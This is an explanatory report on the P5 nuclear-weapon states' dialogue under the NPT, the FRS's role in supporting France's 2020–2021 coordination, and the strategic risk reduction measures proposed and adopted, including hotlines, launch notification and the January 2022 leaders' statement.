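# The Fondation pour la recherche stratégique on the P5 process and strategic risk reduction

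## What is the P5 process, and what does "strategic risk" mean in it?

The P5 process is a regular dialogue among China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States about their nuclear weapons and their duties under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The five are called the P5 because they are the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. They are also the only states that the NPT recognises as holding nuclear weapons. Since 2009 their officials have met to compare nuclear policies, prepare for the treaty's conferences and, increasingly, discuss how to keep a crisis among them from leading to the use of nuclear weapons. They call this effort to prevent nuclear use strategic risk reduction, and governments disagree about what it should cover.

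The Fondation pour la recherche stratégique (FRS), a think tank in Paris, has studied this dialogue and has supported it under a mandate from the French foreign ministry. According to the directory On Think Tanks, Pierre Joxe founded the FRS in 1992, and a decree of 26 February 1993 made it a "public utility foundation", a French legal status for non-profit bodies. It has 32 employees and works on defence and international security. Two of its researchers, Emmanuelle Maitre and Benjamin Hautecouverture, have written on the five and the NPT. Maitre works on deterrence and arms control, and Hautecouverture works on non-proliferation and disarmament. The French parliament's defence committee heard Maitre on deterrence in April 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 43* (2026).

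### The bargain in the treaty

Pugwash (2009), the scientists' movement for disarmament, summarises the NPT's bargain as an agreement that states with nuclear weapons will give them up and the rest will not acquire them. The treaty's commitment to disarmament is looser than this summary suggests. Non-nuclear-weapon states renounce the weapons outright and accept inspection of their nuclear activities by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, Article IV confirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI obliges every party "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline. The five nuclear-weapon states accepted this duty again in a joint statement to the 2010 NPT conference, the *Note verbale dated 5 May 2010* (2010), but added that all other states must help by creating the necessary security environment. States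 have long disagreed over whether disarmament must wait for better conditions, and the same disagreement recurs in the debate over risk.

Parties normally hold a Review Conference every five years to assess the treaty and try to agree on a final document. In *The P5 Process*, a study for the European Leadership Network (ELN), a London-based security think tank, Hoell (2019) calls a consensus document the standard measure of success. The 2005 conference ended without one. The 2010 conference adopted an Action Plan, but the 2015 conference again ended without a consensus document because parties disagreed over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East.

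### How the five came to meet

Des Browne, then British defence secretary, proposed the meetings in February 2008. *Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo, 2020), the fullest public account of the process, shows that the original idea was only a technical conference where the five's weapons laboratories would work on verifying the dismantling of warheads. By the time the five met in London on 3 and 4 September 2009, the agenda had grown to include doctrines, terminology and nuclear accidents, and most of the participants were policy officials. Their governments wanted to show activity because, after the failure of 2005, they faced the prospect of another in 2010, and a visible dialogue might persuade other parties that the five took Article VI seriously.

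FRS texts differ on when the P5 process began, but the five states' own documents show that it was 2009. Maitre (2020), in *The P5 Process*, dates the initial phase from 2003 to 2013, while the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique's *Strategic Risk Reduction and the P5 process*, a notice for a webinar that Maitre moderated, gives 2009. The earliest statement in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament* (2026) is from London in September 2009, and in their December 2021 communiqué the five said the process had been established twelve years earlier. The year 2003 is probably a slip, since it is five years before even Browne's proposal.

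The five take turns coordinating the process, a role some sources call the presidency or the chair. The coordinator convenes the others, organises the year's work and usually hosts a formal conference. After London, the conferences were held in Paris in 2011, Washington in 2012, Geneva in 2013 (with Russia coordinating), Beijing in 2014, London in 2015 and Washington in 2016. The rotation then stalled. France had offered to host in 2017 but did not, and Russia, next in the order, convened no conference in 2018. Hoell and Persbo blame worsening relations among the five. Lower-level contacts continued, and China revived the conferences in Beijing on 30 January 2019.

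Between conferences, senior officials meet alongside United Nations and NPT sessions, ambassadors confer in Geneva, and experts discuss single topics. Officials told Hoell and Persbo that the process is "inherently informal" and must stay that way to adjust quickly. Outsiders blame this informality for how little they know about the process. Browne, who created it, later called it "a cartel" after being disappointed by the lack of progress on disarmament. Maitre reports that officials in Paris have heard this criticism but find it irrelevant, given how little the five agree on.

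### A glossary and a form

The P5 divided their early work into topics, each with a lead country. Verification of disarmament, Browne's original subject, made little progress. Britain and the United States presented their bilateral work, but Russia feared that joint work with non-nuclear-weapon states would reveal sensitive information and might breach the NPT's ban on passing on weapons technology. Hoell found that the subject was no longer on the agenda by 2019.

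China led the P5's work on a glossary of nuclear terms. The idea came from American and Soviet negotiators, who had found that the two sides used the same word for different things. The first edition, published in 2015, disappointed many readers because the five states had borrowed some definitions from existing glossaries and left out disarmament terms. Officials from the five replied that the terms they could not agree on were the useful part, since these taught each side how the others think. That may be true, but when Hoell asked for the national positions on any disputed term, none of the officials could supply one.

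France led the work on a common form for reporting to the NPT's other members. The five agreed on the framework in 2013, showed each other national reports based on it in Beijing in April 2014, and used it at the 2015 Review Conference. Maitre connects France's interest with President Nicolas Sarkozy's decision in March 2008 to disclose the size of the French arsenal. China is far more cautious and believes that publishing a warhead count could weaken its security, so a form it would accept could hardly require one. Many non-nuclear-weapon states had hoped for more, and the Non-proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of twelve that includes Germany and Japan, had sent its own suggestions for the format.

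Some non-nuclear-weapon states wanted more than the 2015 form. In *Measures to reduce the breadth of risks associated with nuclear weapons* (2022), a working paper for the Review Conference, seventeen of them asked for standardised figures on the number, type and alert status of warheads, delivery vehicles, fissile material produced for military purposes, and spending on modernisation. Maitre defends the 2015 form on the modest ground that it remains the only template all five nuclear-weapon states accept.

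### The work plan of 2019

The five agreed on their first formal work plan in Beijing in January 2019, with results due at the Review Conference then scheduled for 2020. Maitre places the agreement in the spring, which fits the public reading of the plan by the Chinese official Fu Cong in New York on 1 May.

| Topic | Lead | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear doctrines | United Kingdom | Explain the five's policies at a joint event during the Review Conference |
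| Treaty banning production of fissile material for weapons | France | Substantive talks on technical issues |
| Glossary of nuclear terms | China | New results to submit to the Review Conference |
| Nuclear-weapon-free zone in Southeast Asia | China | Renewed talks with the region's states on a protocol for the five to sign |
| Peaceful uses of nuclear energy | None named; meetings in Vienna | Closer cooperation, including on safety and security |

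Maitre writes that each of the five states picked a topic to lead. Hoell and Persbo, however, list China as leading two topics and name no lead for peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

France insisted on including the fissile material treaty, which would stop the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for bombs. The treaty is the main priority of French disarmament policy, and France wanted to keep the five's support for it coordinated, but that support was uneven. Russian officials called the treaty "obsolete" because moratoria on production already existed, while Western officials worried that China had declared no moratorium and could expand its arsenal quickly. France hosted two expert meetings, in September 2019 and January 2020, but negotiations on the treaty itself did not begin.

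The participants had more praise for the talks on doctrine, meaning a state's declared policy on what its nuclear weapons are for and when it might use them. Before a session in New York in October 2019, the five exchanged their doctrines. At the session they gave short national statements and questioned one another. Officials from all five spoke of the "immense value" of the exchange. When asked in London in February 2020 to name one misunderstanding it had cleared up, they declined. Hoell and Persbo suspect that they wanted to spare individual states embarrassment. That is plausible, but outsiders have only the participants' word that the exchange was valuable. In London the five also decided to make the talks permanent and to deepen their dialogue on strategic risk reduction.

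### Four routes to nuclear use

What such a dialogue should try to prevent depends on how a nuclear weapon might come to be used. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Wan, 2019), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes four routes.

Doctrinal use is the use of nuclear weapons in line with a state's declared policy. For example, Russia's 2014 military doctrine reserved the right to respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack that threatened the state's existence. Leaders judge when an attack meets that condition, so if they misread the enemy, they can order a strike that still follows the doctrine.

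Escalatory use grows out of a crisis or a war already under way. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the US Navy dropped depth charges and hand grenades to signal Soviet submarines to surface, not knowing that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. One captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo and, by some accounts, decided against firing only after consulting his officers.

A rogue officer might also set off a weapon without the state's approval, or a terrorist group might set off a stolen or crude device. Wan illustrates the risk of unauthorised use with the attempted coup of August 1991, when the plotters cut off the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and civilians lost control of the Soviet arsenal for about three days. Loyal officers reportedly disabled the briefcase used to order a launch.

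Accidental use starts with human or technical error. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles in flight, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that the alarm was false.

The routes overlap. If Soviet rules required an order from Moscow to fire the torpedo, which is disputed, the 1962 submarine incident came close to unauthorised use. But the routes call for different remedies. Locks, safeguards and better sensors help against accident and theft, and hotlines help in a crisis. To lower the doctrinal risk, a state has to narrow the circumstances in which it would use nuclear weapons at all, which affects deterrence.

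### "Nuclear" or "strategic" risk

Nuclear risk reduction aims to lower the chance of nuclear use, whether deliberate, accidental or unauthorised. Strategic risk reduction is broader and also covers conventional conflict, misread intentions and non-nuclear systems that could lead to nuclear use. The P5 adopted the broader approach in *Strategic risk reduction* (2021), a joint working paper for the Review Conference. They aim to reduce the risk of both nuclear use and armed conflict involving states that possess nuclear weapons, through dialogue, clearer communication and tools for managing crises. Not all other governments have adopted this approach, and UNIDIR (2026) found that differing views on the scope and purpose of risk reduction still complicated the talks.

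The five states' definition of strategic risk includes conventional war, but their stated concern is nuclear use based on "incorrect assumptions". The definition offers little help against a strike that a government orders knowingly and in line with its policy. The five also accept that ambiguity is inherent in some deterrence strategies.

This suits France, which, Maitre writes, uses the P5 format to promote a view of risk that goes beyond the traditional "nuclear risk reduction". The fullest argument for this wider view is Corentin Brustlein's *Strategic Risk Reduction between Nuclear-Weapons Possessors* (2021), published by Ifri, another French institute. It argues that the dangers of a conflict between nuclear powers differ in nature and severity from those of a technical incident, and that diplomats should deal with the conflict first. It also argues for including non-nuclear forces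 in the discussion because they increasingly affect the strategic balance. Brustlein wants risk reduction to complement deterrence and warns that badly chosen measures could make war more likely. For example, Wan notes that some see taking weapons off high alert as protection against a mistaken launch, while others see it as an invitation to strike first.

French experts expressed similar views at a 2023 UNIDIR retreat in Montreux. *Nuclear Risks* (Baklitskiy and Opatowski, 2024) reports that they named deliberate escalation based on misperception as the most important strategic risk, and wanted both a credible deterrent and risk reduction. They were describing the French government's thinking but did not speak on its behalf.

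To many non-nuclear-weapon states, risk reduction seems like a way to preserve deterrence. Meier and Hoell (2020) point out in *Getting P5 strategic risk reduction right* that the five count it as genuine progress under Article VI, whereas states outside the nuclear alliances fear that it deflects pressure to cut arsenals. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of six states that includes Egypt and Ireland, said in January 2022 that without a direct link to elimination, such measures feed "the illusion that we can live with nuclear weapons indefinitely". The seventeen states of the 2022 working paper added that their support for risk reduction does not imply support for possessing nuclear weapons.

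The critics can also draw on the Montreux discussion. Baklitskiy and Opatowski write that inadvertent escalation gets so much attention partly because it fits the worldview of the nuclear-weapon states, and partly because familiar tools, such as hotlines and notifications, can address it without affecting capabilities or national priorities. The five can therefore work on this risk without changing their arsenals or doctrines.

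One argument for looking beyond nuclear weapons is that a programme confined to them would miss a likely path to nuclear war. In *Working paper on strategic risk reduction*, a joint text of the ELN and the FRS, Hoell (2022) argues that geopolitical tension raises the danger of a conventional conflict, which could then escalate unintentionally into a nuclear one. Wan's study explains how this could happen. Some satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an attack meant to hamper a conventional campaign may look like the start of a nuclear one. A country under attack from a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres on its way to the target, may not know until the last moment what the vehicle will hit or whether its warhead is nuclear.

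The reply is convincing on this point, and some of the critics in effect concede it, since the seventeen states themselves ask governments to avoid installations and weapon platforms that serve both nuclear and conventional purposes. But the reply does not answer their complaint about Article VI, which concerns disarmament. The five want credit under that article for a hotline, which may well prevent a war without removing any warheads.

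NATO's non-nuclear members are between the camps and disagree among themselves. Meier and Hoell report that Germany wanted the five to do more, while Poland and other eastern allies worried that the alliance's nuclear powers might go too far and weaken the deterrent that protects them. Germany also belongs to the Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear-weapon states that jointly proposes risk reduction and disarmament steps.

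## What did the FRS argue and do around France's coordination of the P5?

In April 2020, five months before France took over the coordination of the P5 process, the ELN published Maitre's article on French views of the process, the first in a series on the views of the five states. She mostly reports what French officials think. Her own conclusions are fewer and express more doubt. The difference matters because the French foreign ministry engaged the FRS to support France's coordination.

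### The French case and Maitre's doubts

According to Maitre, Paris values the format largely because it shows that the NPT's division between nuclear-weapon states and everyone else still matters. The five have special obligations under the treaty, and French officials believe that the treaty's health depends on the five coordinating some of their positions. Officials also value the regular meetings because they keep governments that are increasingly at odds talking about nuclear policy. Because the five have opened part of the process to some non-nuclear-weapon states, officials think they can also answer some of those states' concerns together.

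France's reply to the cartel charge is that the five agree on very little. In support, Maitre cites the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. All five publicly oppose it, but she reports that they differ greatly on how much the group should talk about it.

The example is weak because it shows only a disagreement over tactics. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) includes a Chinese briefing on the January 2019 Beijing conference, where all five took the position that the ban treaty contradicts the NPT and risks undermining it. The members of a cartel need to agree only on what they protect, and critics think the five protect their own status. France comes close to conceding this in its main reason for valuing the format. The French reply works better against the stronger accusation that the five settle nuclear policy among themselves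 behind closed doors, which they plainly do not manage to do.

Maitre reports strong French support for the talks about doctrines. Officials in Paris regard the meetings as thorough and think that frank private debate helps each side understand its rivals' policies. Maitre, however, finds it hard to tell what the talks add to the bilateral strategic dialogues among the United States, Russia and China. France takes no part in those dialogues, which is probably one reason it cares more about the P5 than some of its partners do. Maitre suspects that officials in Paris are more convinced than those elsewhere that the process will stay useful.

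Participants had raised a deeper doubt six months earlier, at a roundtable on European strategies for strategic risk reduction that the FRS hosted on 1 October 2019. The Dutch foreign ministry sponsored it, and the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a London think tank, led the discussion among think tank experts and officials from European governments, the European Union and NATO. Paul (2020), in *Perspectives from Paris*, summarises the debate without attributing views to anyone, as the rules of the meeting required, so none of those views can count as the FRS's position.

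The participants agreed that sustained dialogue on doctrine was useful, but some argued that policymakers overuse the idea of misunderstanding. The group asked whether states really misread each other or were "just not listening or deliberately manipulating perspectives". Some thought that Russia deliberately stoked nuclear fears to divide Europe from the United States. If so, a dialogue about those fears could teach Moscow which threats work best. That would make the doctrine talks less valuable, but they would still have some use because a government that makes threats deliberately can still misjudge how the other side will respond.

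Participants also discussed "sole purpose" declarations, by which a state announces that it keeps nuclear weapons only to deter nuclear threats. Someone objected that France could not make one, because it reserves its deterrent for any strategic threat to its vital interests. Paul adds that this wish for flexibility can often harm diplomacy within the NPT. French officials therefore have a deliberately vague policy to explain to their Chinese and Russian counterparts.

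The roundtable produced many practical ideas, including hotlines among all states with nuclear weapons, notification of missile launches, risk reduction centres in all five nuclear-weapon states, and a code of conduct for destabilising cyber operations. Participants disagreed over how states should adopt them. Some favoured a "gift basket", in which each state offers whatever measures suit it. Others feared that this would undercut negotiated agreements, where each side gives something up. One view was that states would take such measures on their own and use the NPT only to report on them.

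Maitre ends her article by discussing the scope of the P5 process. She thinks Paris would probably like to add topics not directly linked to the NPT's review, but finds it hard to see how far the other four would agree. She writes that after the Review Conference, which she expected to be difficult, it would be necessary to consider whether the process could stay relevant without rethinking what it covers. She does not attribute this conclusion to officials, but it is in line with what she says Paris already favoured.

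### A mandate from the foreign ministry

France succeeded Britain as coordinator of the P5 in September 2020. In an invitation to a webinar a year later, the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique said that the French foreign ministry had tasked it with "accompanying" the French presidency of the P5. Diplomats handled the negotiations, while the foundation's job was to foster debate between governmental and non-governmental experts. It organised regular seminars and webinars on the main issues in the NPT's review.

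The webinar, the second in the series, took place on 29 September 2021 and covered strategic risk reduction and the P5 process. Maitre moderated. The speakers were Wilfred Wan of UNIDIR, Shatabhisha Shetty, executive director of the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, and Anastasia Malygina, an associate professor at St Petersburg State University. UNREC, the United Nations disarmament centre for Africa, also took part. During the coordination period, the FRS also worked with the ELN on proposals for the five states, which the two organisations published in January 2022.

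The mandate made the FRS part of a French diplomatic effort that its researchers also analysed. *No such thing as a free donation*, a study of who funds nuclear policy research, gives general grounds for caution about such arrangements. It found that effectively all of the 45 leading think tanks it covered took money from nuclear weapons contractors or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, and it concluded from interviews and funding data that this affects intellectual freedom. The FRS's position is therefore ordinary for its field, which is little reassurance, but the study cannot show that the ministry's mandate changed anything the FRS wrote.

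The FRS's ties to the French state also predate the mandate. The FRS and Ifri have run a training programme on deterrence and non-proliferation since 2015 with the government's support, according to Ifri's *Nuclear and Strategy Network*. The same researchers write about France's own weapons. A list kept by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium includes a paper by Hautecouverture and Maitre on President Emmanuel Macron's February 2020 nuclear speech, and several 2020 and 2021 issues of the FRS's deterrence bulletin, the *Observatoire de la dissuasion*.

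The best evidence of the FRS's independence is its work, which is mixed on this point. Maitre separates what "Paris believes" from her own judgement and admits doubts that a government spokesman would have left out. But her doubts concern what the other four states will accept and what the format can achieve. She never asks whether French policy is right, for example whether France should put its own arsenal or doctrine up for discussion. Her article therefore explains French thinking well but is a poor basis for judging it. Because the FRS helped with France's coordination of the process, it is also not well placed to assess how well France did.

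### Delays, and a conference in Paris

In February 2021, a French official said that France, as coordinator, wanted a concrete result on each of the five topics in the 2019 work plan and achievements that would outlast the Review Conference, according to Arms Control Today's *France to Coordinate P5 Process* (2021).

The pandemic slowed the process. France had planned to hold the formal conference in July 2021, but postponed it after the Review Conference moved to early 2022. Philippe Bertoux, the French foreign ministry's director of strategic affairs, instead chaired an online meeting of senior officials on 8 July. According to France's report on the meeting, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the five agreed to resume expert meetings on the fissile material treaty, recognised strategic risk reduction as an increasingly important subject for long-term work,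 and scheduled meetings with the Stockholm Initiative and the Non-proliferation and Disarmament Initiative.

The conference finally took place in Paris on 2 and 3 December 2021. Hwang (2022), France's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, gave the French government's account in *Déclaration de la France en tant que coordinatrice du format P5*. He listed three finished joint texts: a working paper on strategic risk reduction, a statement on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and a second edition of the glossary. He also noted that the five states had adopted a joint communiqué for the first time in many years. The record supports this, since the host government had reported the results alone after the 2019 and 2020 conferences.

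France fell short of the aim of February 2021. Hwang's list contains no joint text on the fissile material treaty, although this was France's own topic and Maitre had written that France was preparing a working paper or declaration on it. In the communiqué, the five only repeated their support for negotiations. They recalled the importance of further discussions on the nuclear-weapon-free zone in Southeast Asia but signed nothing on it.

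At the London conference of 2020, the five had dealt with strategic risk reduction under the heading of doctrines. The Paris communiqué gave it a separate entry, and the five promised to continue the work through the next NPT review cycle. The agenda grew a little in the direction France wanted, though it stayed within the NPT framework that Maitre thought might be too narrow.

### What civil society asked for

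In the week before the conference, about 20 members of civil society met to discuss the future of the process. Their rapporteur, Sebastian Brixey-Williams of BASIC, presented their recommendations in Paris on 2 December and thanked the FRS and the French government for including non-governmental voices (*The Way Forward*, 2021). The FRS did not adopt the recommendations as its own.

The participants mainly wanted the five to hold continuing two-way discussions with other states and civil society, including on uncomfortable subjects, rather than brief them after the fact as they were used to doing. There was particular interest in a structured dialogue with the Stockholm Initiative. Some participants also suggested that academics and other non-officials could temporarily take over a topic when it became too difficult for the governments or when officials were too busy. In the communiqué, the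 five described their talks with outsiders as "fruitful" and promised to keep channels open, but they set up no regular dialogue.

Funding was a related problem, because civil society can take part only if the coordinating state pays. Its access therefore depends on what Brixey-Williams called the "whim" of that year's president. The group proposed a stable fund financed by all five states, but the communiqué contains nothing about one. Such a fund would also have eased the difficulty with the FRS's mandate, since a think tank paid by five rival governments depends less on any one of them, though it would still depend on nuclear-weapon states.

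The participants warned the five not to overload the process, and one asked each new coordinator to keep as much of the old agenda as possible. Yet several wanted to add the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the process had dropped under the previous US administration. They accepted that the US Senate was unlikely to approve the treaty, so the group proposed a smaller step, a joint statement in which the five would confirm and spell out their moratoria on testing. All five say that they have stopped testing, but accusations about subcritical tests, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, had shown that they disagree on what counts as a test. The group also asked for more money and political support for the organisation that monitors testing. In Paris, the five recalled the importance of the moratoria but did not define a test.

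This was the first P5 conference since the ban treaty entered into force in January 2021. The participants asked the five for a "live-and-let-live" attitude. Under international law, a state can avoid being bound by a new rule if it persistently objects to it. The group argued that the five could protect their legal position this way and remain civil to the states that had joined. The five had openly declared their opposition to the treaty in Beijing, but the Paris communiqué does not mention it. The speech is very unlikely to explain the omission, since Brixey-Williams gave it on the day the conference opened.

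The last proposal was for the five to discuss their responsibilities with one another. Each would explain why it has nuclear weapons and what it considers the limits of responsible behaviour, and the discussion might produce new norms. This is the most ambitious item on the list, though it requires no treaty or money. It faces the same obstacle as the doctrine talks, because a state that values ambiguity will not want to say exactly where its limits are.

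The Stockholm Initiative's ministers responded coolly to the conference. In a press statement published by the Government of Sweden, they "took note" of the outcome and encouraged the P5 to develop the format to produce more concrete results.

### The Young Professionals Network

Brixey-Williams's one direct criticism of the French hosts was that they seemed not to have held an event for younger experts to present their ideas to senior officials, like the half-day one at King's College London during the 2020 London conference. He told the delegates this was "a great shame", though he allowed that his group might not have heard of such an event. He urged the United States, as the next coordinator, to set up a structured process through which younger experts could send policy recommendations to the P5.

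The communiqué from the same conference partly addressed his point, as the five states decided to launch a pilot project for a Young Professionals Network of academics from their countries. They had probably agreed on this before he spoke, since five governments rarely settle such a text overnight. He was apparently right that younger experts had no event of their own in Paris, but France had not forgotten them.

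*P5 Young Professionals Network*, a call for American applicants by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a network of 15 members, three from each of the five states, who work at universities or think tanks. The states themselves agreed on the age limit of 40. American applicants had to hold a US passport and a relevant master's degree, and CSIS particularly welcomed people from underrepresented groups. The network's purpose is to make the P5 more open to outsiders, develop new ideas for strategic risk reduction, and build a lasting community of young experts across the five countries.

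The network is close to the structured process that Brixey-Williams had asked for. It has an advantage over the London event because a standing group can develop a proposal over several meetings. But it excludes people from the non-nuclear-weapon states and mainly helps experts from the five talk to one another, although the participants had wanted the five to listen more to those states.

The network also faced the funding problem. In the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), Maitre credits France with initiating the network and calls French support and funding "crucial". Lazar-Sury, head of the French delegation, announced in *Concluding remarks* (2026) that France would take over the P5 chair in the summer of 2026, which will again give it a direct say in the matter.

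## Which measures did the FRS propose, and which did the five adopt?

The ELN and the FRS published a joint working paper on strategic risk reduction on 19 January 2022. From June 2020 to December 2021, they had tested its ideas with officials and experts from all five states and some non-nuclear-weapon states. Hoell, who led the ELN's staff work on the P5, is the only named author, and the ELN presents the opinions as his. The paper therefore does not show how far any individual FRS researcher agreed with it.

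Two people from the FRS, Maitre and special adviser François Heisbourg, did sign an earlier text, the European Leadership Network's 2020 *Appeal for P5 states to reduce nuclear weapons risks*, which had 141 signatories from 30 countries. Its main request was for a P5 working group on strategic risk reduction. The signatories also wanted the five to restore contacts between their armed forces, to agree on actions to avoid in space and cyberspace during a crisis, and to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in their security strategies. This last request went further than what Maitre had asked of France in her article that year.

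### What the joint paper proposed

Hoell's central proposal is a working group in which senior officials from the five would discuss strategic risk reduction regularly and with no end date. They would first agree on what the strategic risks are, then adopt a programme of work and carry out measures during the eleventh NPT review cycle, which led up to the 2026 Review Conference. The programme matters more than the group, because the five had already held talks on doctrine that participants praised without naming a result. In a follow-up commentary, the European Leadership Network suggested opening questions, such as which deployments or activities a rival could misread in a crisis, and how missile defences, cyber weapons and hypersonic vehicles affect stability.

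Hoell also wants practical tools against miscalculation, such as hotlines and risk reduction centres. A hotline connects governments or military commands directly. A risk reduction centre is an office, staffed at all hours, that sends and receives agreed notices, for example about missile launches. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026), by Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, lists hotlines linking Moscow with Washington since 1963, with Paris since 1966 and with London since 1967, and linking Beijing with both Moscow and Washington since 1998. It lists none between Beijing and either Paris or London, so a P5 agreement could fill those gaps.

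Hoell took these tools from the Stockholm Initiative, which wants considerably more. Its *A nuclear risk reduction package* (2022), which 31 states supported in its revised version, lists subjects for a P5 working group. Besides miscalculation, they include doctrine, new delivery systems, anti-satellite weapons, and digital technologies such as artificial intelligence, which the sponsors think could increase or reduce nuclear risks. Under doctrine, the sponsors ask for legally binding promises not to use nuclear weapons against states without them, lower alert levels, and a commitment not to develop or deploy certain types of weapon. They also want risk reduction as a standing item in the NPT's review, with officials from nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states reporting on progress.

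The measures Hoell lists do not include the demands on alert levels and weapon types, because the paper focuses on strategic rather than nuclear risk. Leaving them out also made the paper easier for France to accept.

On declarations, Hoell suggests that the five either jointly declare themselves against nuclear war or commit to reducing the role and significance of nuclear weapons in their doctrines. The first would require little of them, while the second would be harder to keep, though the five had already accepted almost the same words in the NPT's 2010 Action Plan.

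The remaining proposal is for regular exchanges on risk reduction between the five and non-nuclear-weapon states. The paper's longer-term aims are the fissile material treaty, the entry into force of the test ban treaty, and a new arms control framework for Europe after the collapse of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. In that 1987 treaty, Washington and Moscow gave up a whole class of land-based missiles.

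### A missile test during a crisis

One case shows how differently these tools work. Suppose that two of the five are close to war, and one test-fires a long-range missile from a submarine. The other side's satellites detect the ignition and its radars track the flight. But, as Maitre explains in *The HCoC and Strategic Risk Reduction* (2023), it can be hard to tell a test from a civilian rocket launch or an attack. Officers may think that the war has begun. If they rule that out, their government may still see the launch as a threat, or suspect that the test hides preparations for a real strike. The launch may also be a routine test that was scheduled a year earlier and never cancelled.

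On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators reportedly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American submarine-launched missile. Russian forces went on alert, and officials readied President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before the error became clear.

A launch can also carry, or seem to carry, a political message. On 6 July 2026 China fired a submarine-launched missile about 7,300 kilometres from the South China Sea into the Pacific, and its military called the test routine. Rodgers, Lin and Li (2026), in *China’s SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification*, think it was far from routine. The test took place on the day Australia signed a defence treaty with Fiji and during a large American-led naval exercise, and they believe Beijing probably wanted to show its resolve and its frustration with America's allies.

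Prior notice mainly helps officers avoid mistaking a missile test for an attack. Under the Hague Code of Conduct, a politically binding agreement of 2002, a state announces the general class of the missile, the launch area, the planned direction and the time window, so that radar operators can compare what they see with what they expect. But the notice has to reach them, and in 1995 the Russian foreign ministry failed to pass on Norway's announcement of its rocket launch. Notice also does not explain why a government would test a missile during a crisis, and a government that fears a surprise attack may not believe the notice.

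Launch notification is uneven among the five. The United States and Russia have exchanged launch notifications under a 1988 agreement, and Russia and China have a later agreement. China has none with the United States and has not joined the Hague Code. According to Rodgers and colleagues, China gave Washington and Tokyo only hours of warning before the July 2026 test, and Australia about 23 hours. On 11 August, 41 governments, including Britain, France and the United States but not Russia or China, asked for at least 24 hours' notice in the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), published by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs.

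The alarmed government could use a hotline to ask what was happening and learn things that no standard notice contains, such as why the test went ahead and whether another would follow. But there is little time for this once a missile is in the air, and the caller has to believe the answer. In 1995 the Russians would have been calling Washington about a rocket that the Americans had not launched. A hotline is probably more useful in the hours before and after a test, when leaders can still agree to postpone the next one.

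A declaration against nuclear war does not help officers identify the object on their radar screen, even if both governments signed it sincerely. At most, it gives one side a reason to call off the test and gives other states a text to cite if that side goes ahead. Prior notice helps most in this case because it works before anyone has to make a decision under pressure.

Maitre's own suggestions concern launch notifications and are more specific than anything in the joint paper. She wants states to define more clearly and broadly which launches they must announce, since some members of the Hague Code leave out missiles with a range below 500 kilometres. She would also consider adding some cruise missiles. Alberque and colleagues recommend using the P5 process to press China towards formal exchanges of notifications, but the history of such exchanges suggests that ambitious schemes are risky.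 The modest 1988 agreement has outlasted many political crises, whereas American and Russian plans for a joint data exchange centre failed because of mistrust and disputes over missile defence. The Stockholm Initiative's joint data centres could fail for the same reasons.

### What the five promised in December 2021

The five submitted a working paper to the NPT Review Conference on 7 December 2021, six weeks before the ELN and the FRS published theirs. In it, the five define strategic risk broadly and otherwise mostly list what they already do, including hotlines, launch notification agreements, bilateral talks on strategic stability, the glossary, the doctrine talks and the P5 process itself.

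The five end with their main commitment, which is to continue their exchanges after the Review Conference through a working group on doctrines and strategic risk reduction, which they treat as "separate but related topics". Military experts will attend as well as diplomats, which is a real gain because much of the risk comes from misread military activity. The group will share ideas and "explore opportunities for practical measures", but the five set no timetable and name no new measure that they intend to adopt. They also write that bilateral channels are the place for frank exchanges on specific flashpoints, so the group will probably not deal with the disputes most likely to lead to war.

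The five write that non-nuclear-weapon states "can, and should, contribute" to reducing risk, but they offer these states no regular meetings, just as the Paris communiqué offered none.

### The statement of 3 January 2022

Four weeks later the leaders of the five issued a political text, the P5's *Joint Statement by the United Nations Security Council Permanent Members* (2022). They had meant it for the Review Conference, which was due to open the next day, and published it even though the conference had been postponed again.

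The leaders begin by calling the avoidance of war between nuclear-weapon states and the reduction of strategic risks their "foremost responsibilities". Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, took this to mean that any war between nuclear-armed states, including a conventional one, is inadmissible, according to TASS's *Joint statement of five nuclear powers’ leaders initiated by Russia*. The leaders' wording is weaker, because it describes a responsibility rather than a prohibition and covers only wars between nuclear-weapon states.

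The leaders then affirm, in the statement's best-known sentence, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used these words at their Geneva summit in 1985, but the five states had never affirmed them together. The leaders add that nuclear weapons, as long as they exist, should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war".

These two sentences are in tension. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) argued that a state cannot consistently renounce nuclear war and reserve the right to use nuclear weapons first, as all of the five except China do. It concluded that the other four should also renounce first use. But the leaders wrote "deter aggression" rather than "deter nuclear attack", which leaves room to threaten a nuclear response to a conventional invasion. SIPRI argues well for what a government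 should do if it takes the 1985 sentence seriously, but its argument is less convincing as an account of what the five agreed to.

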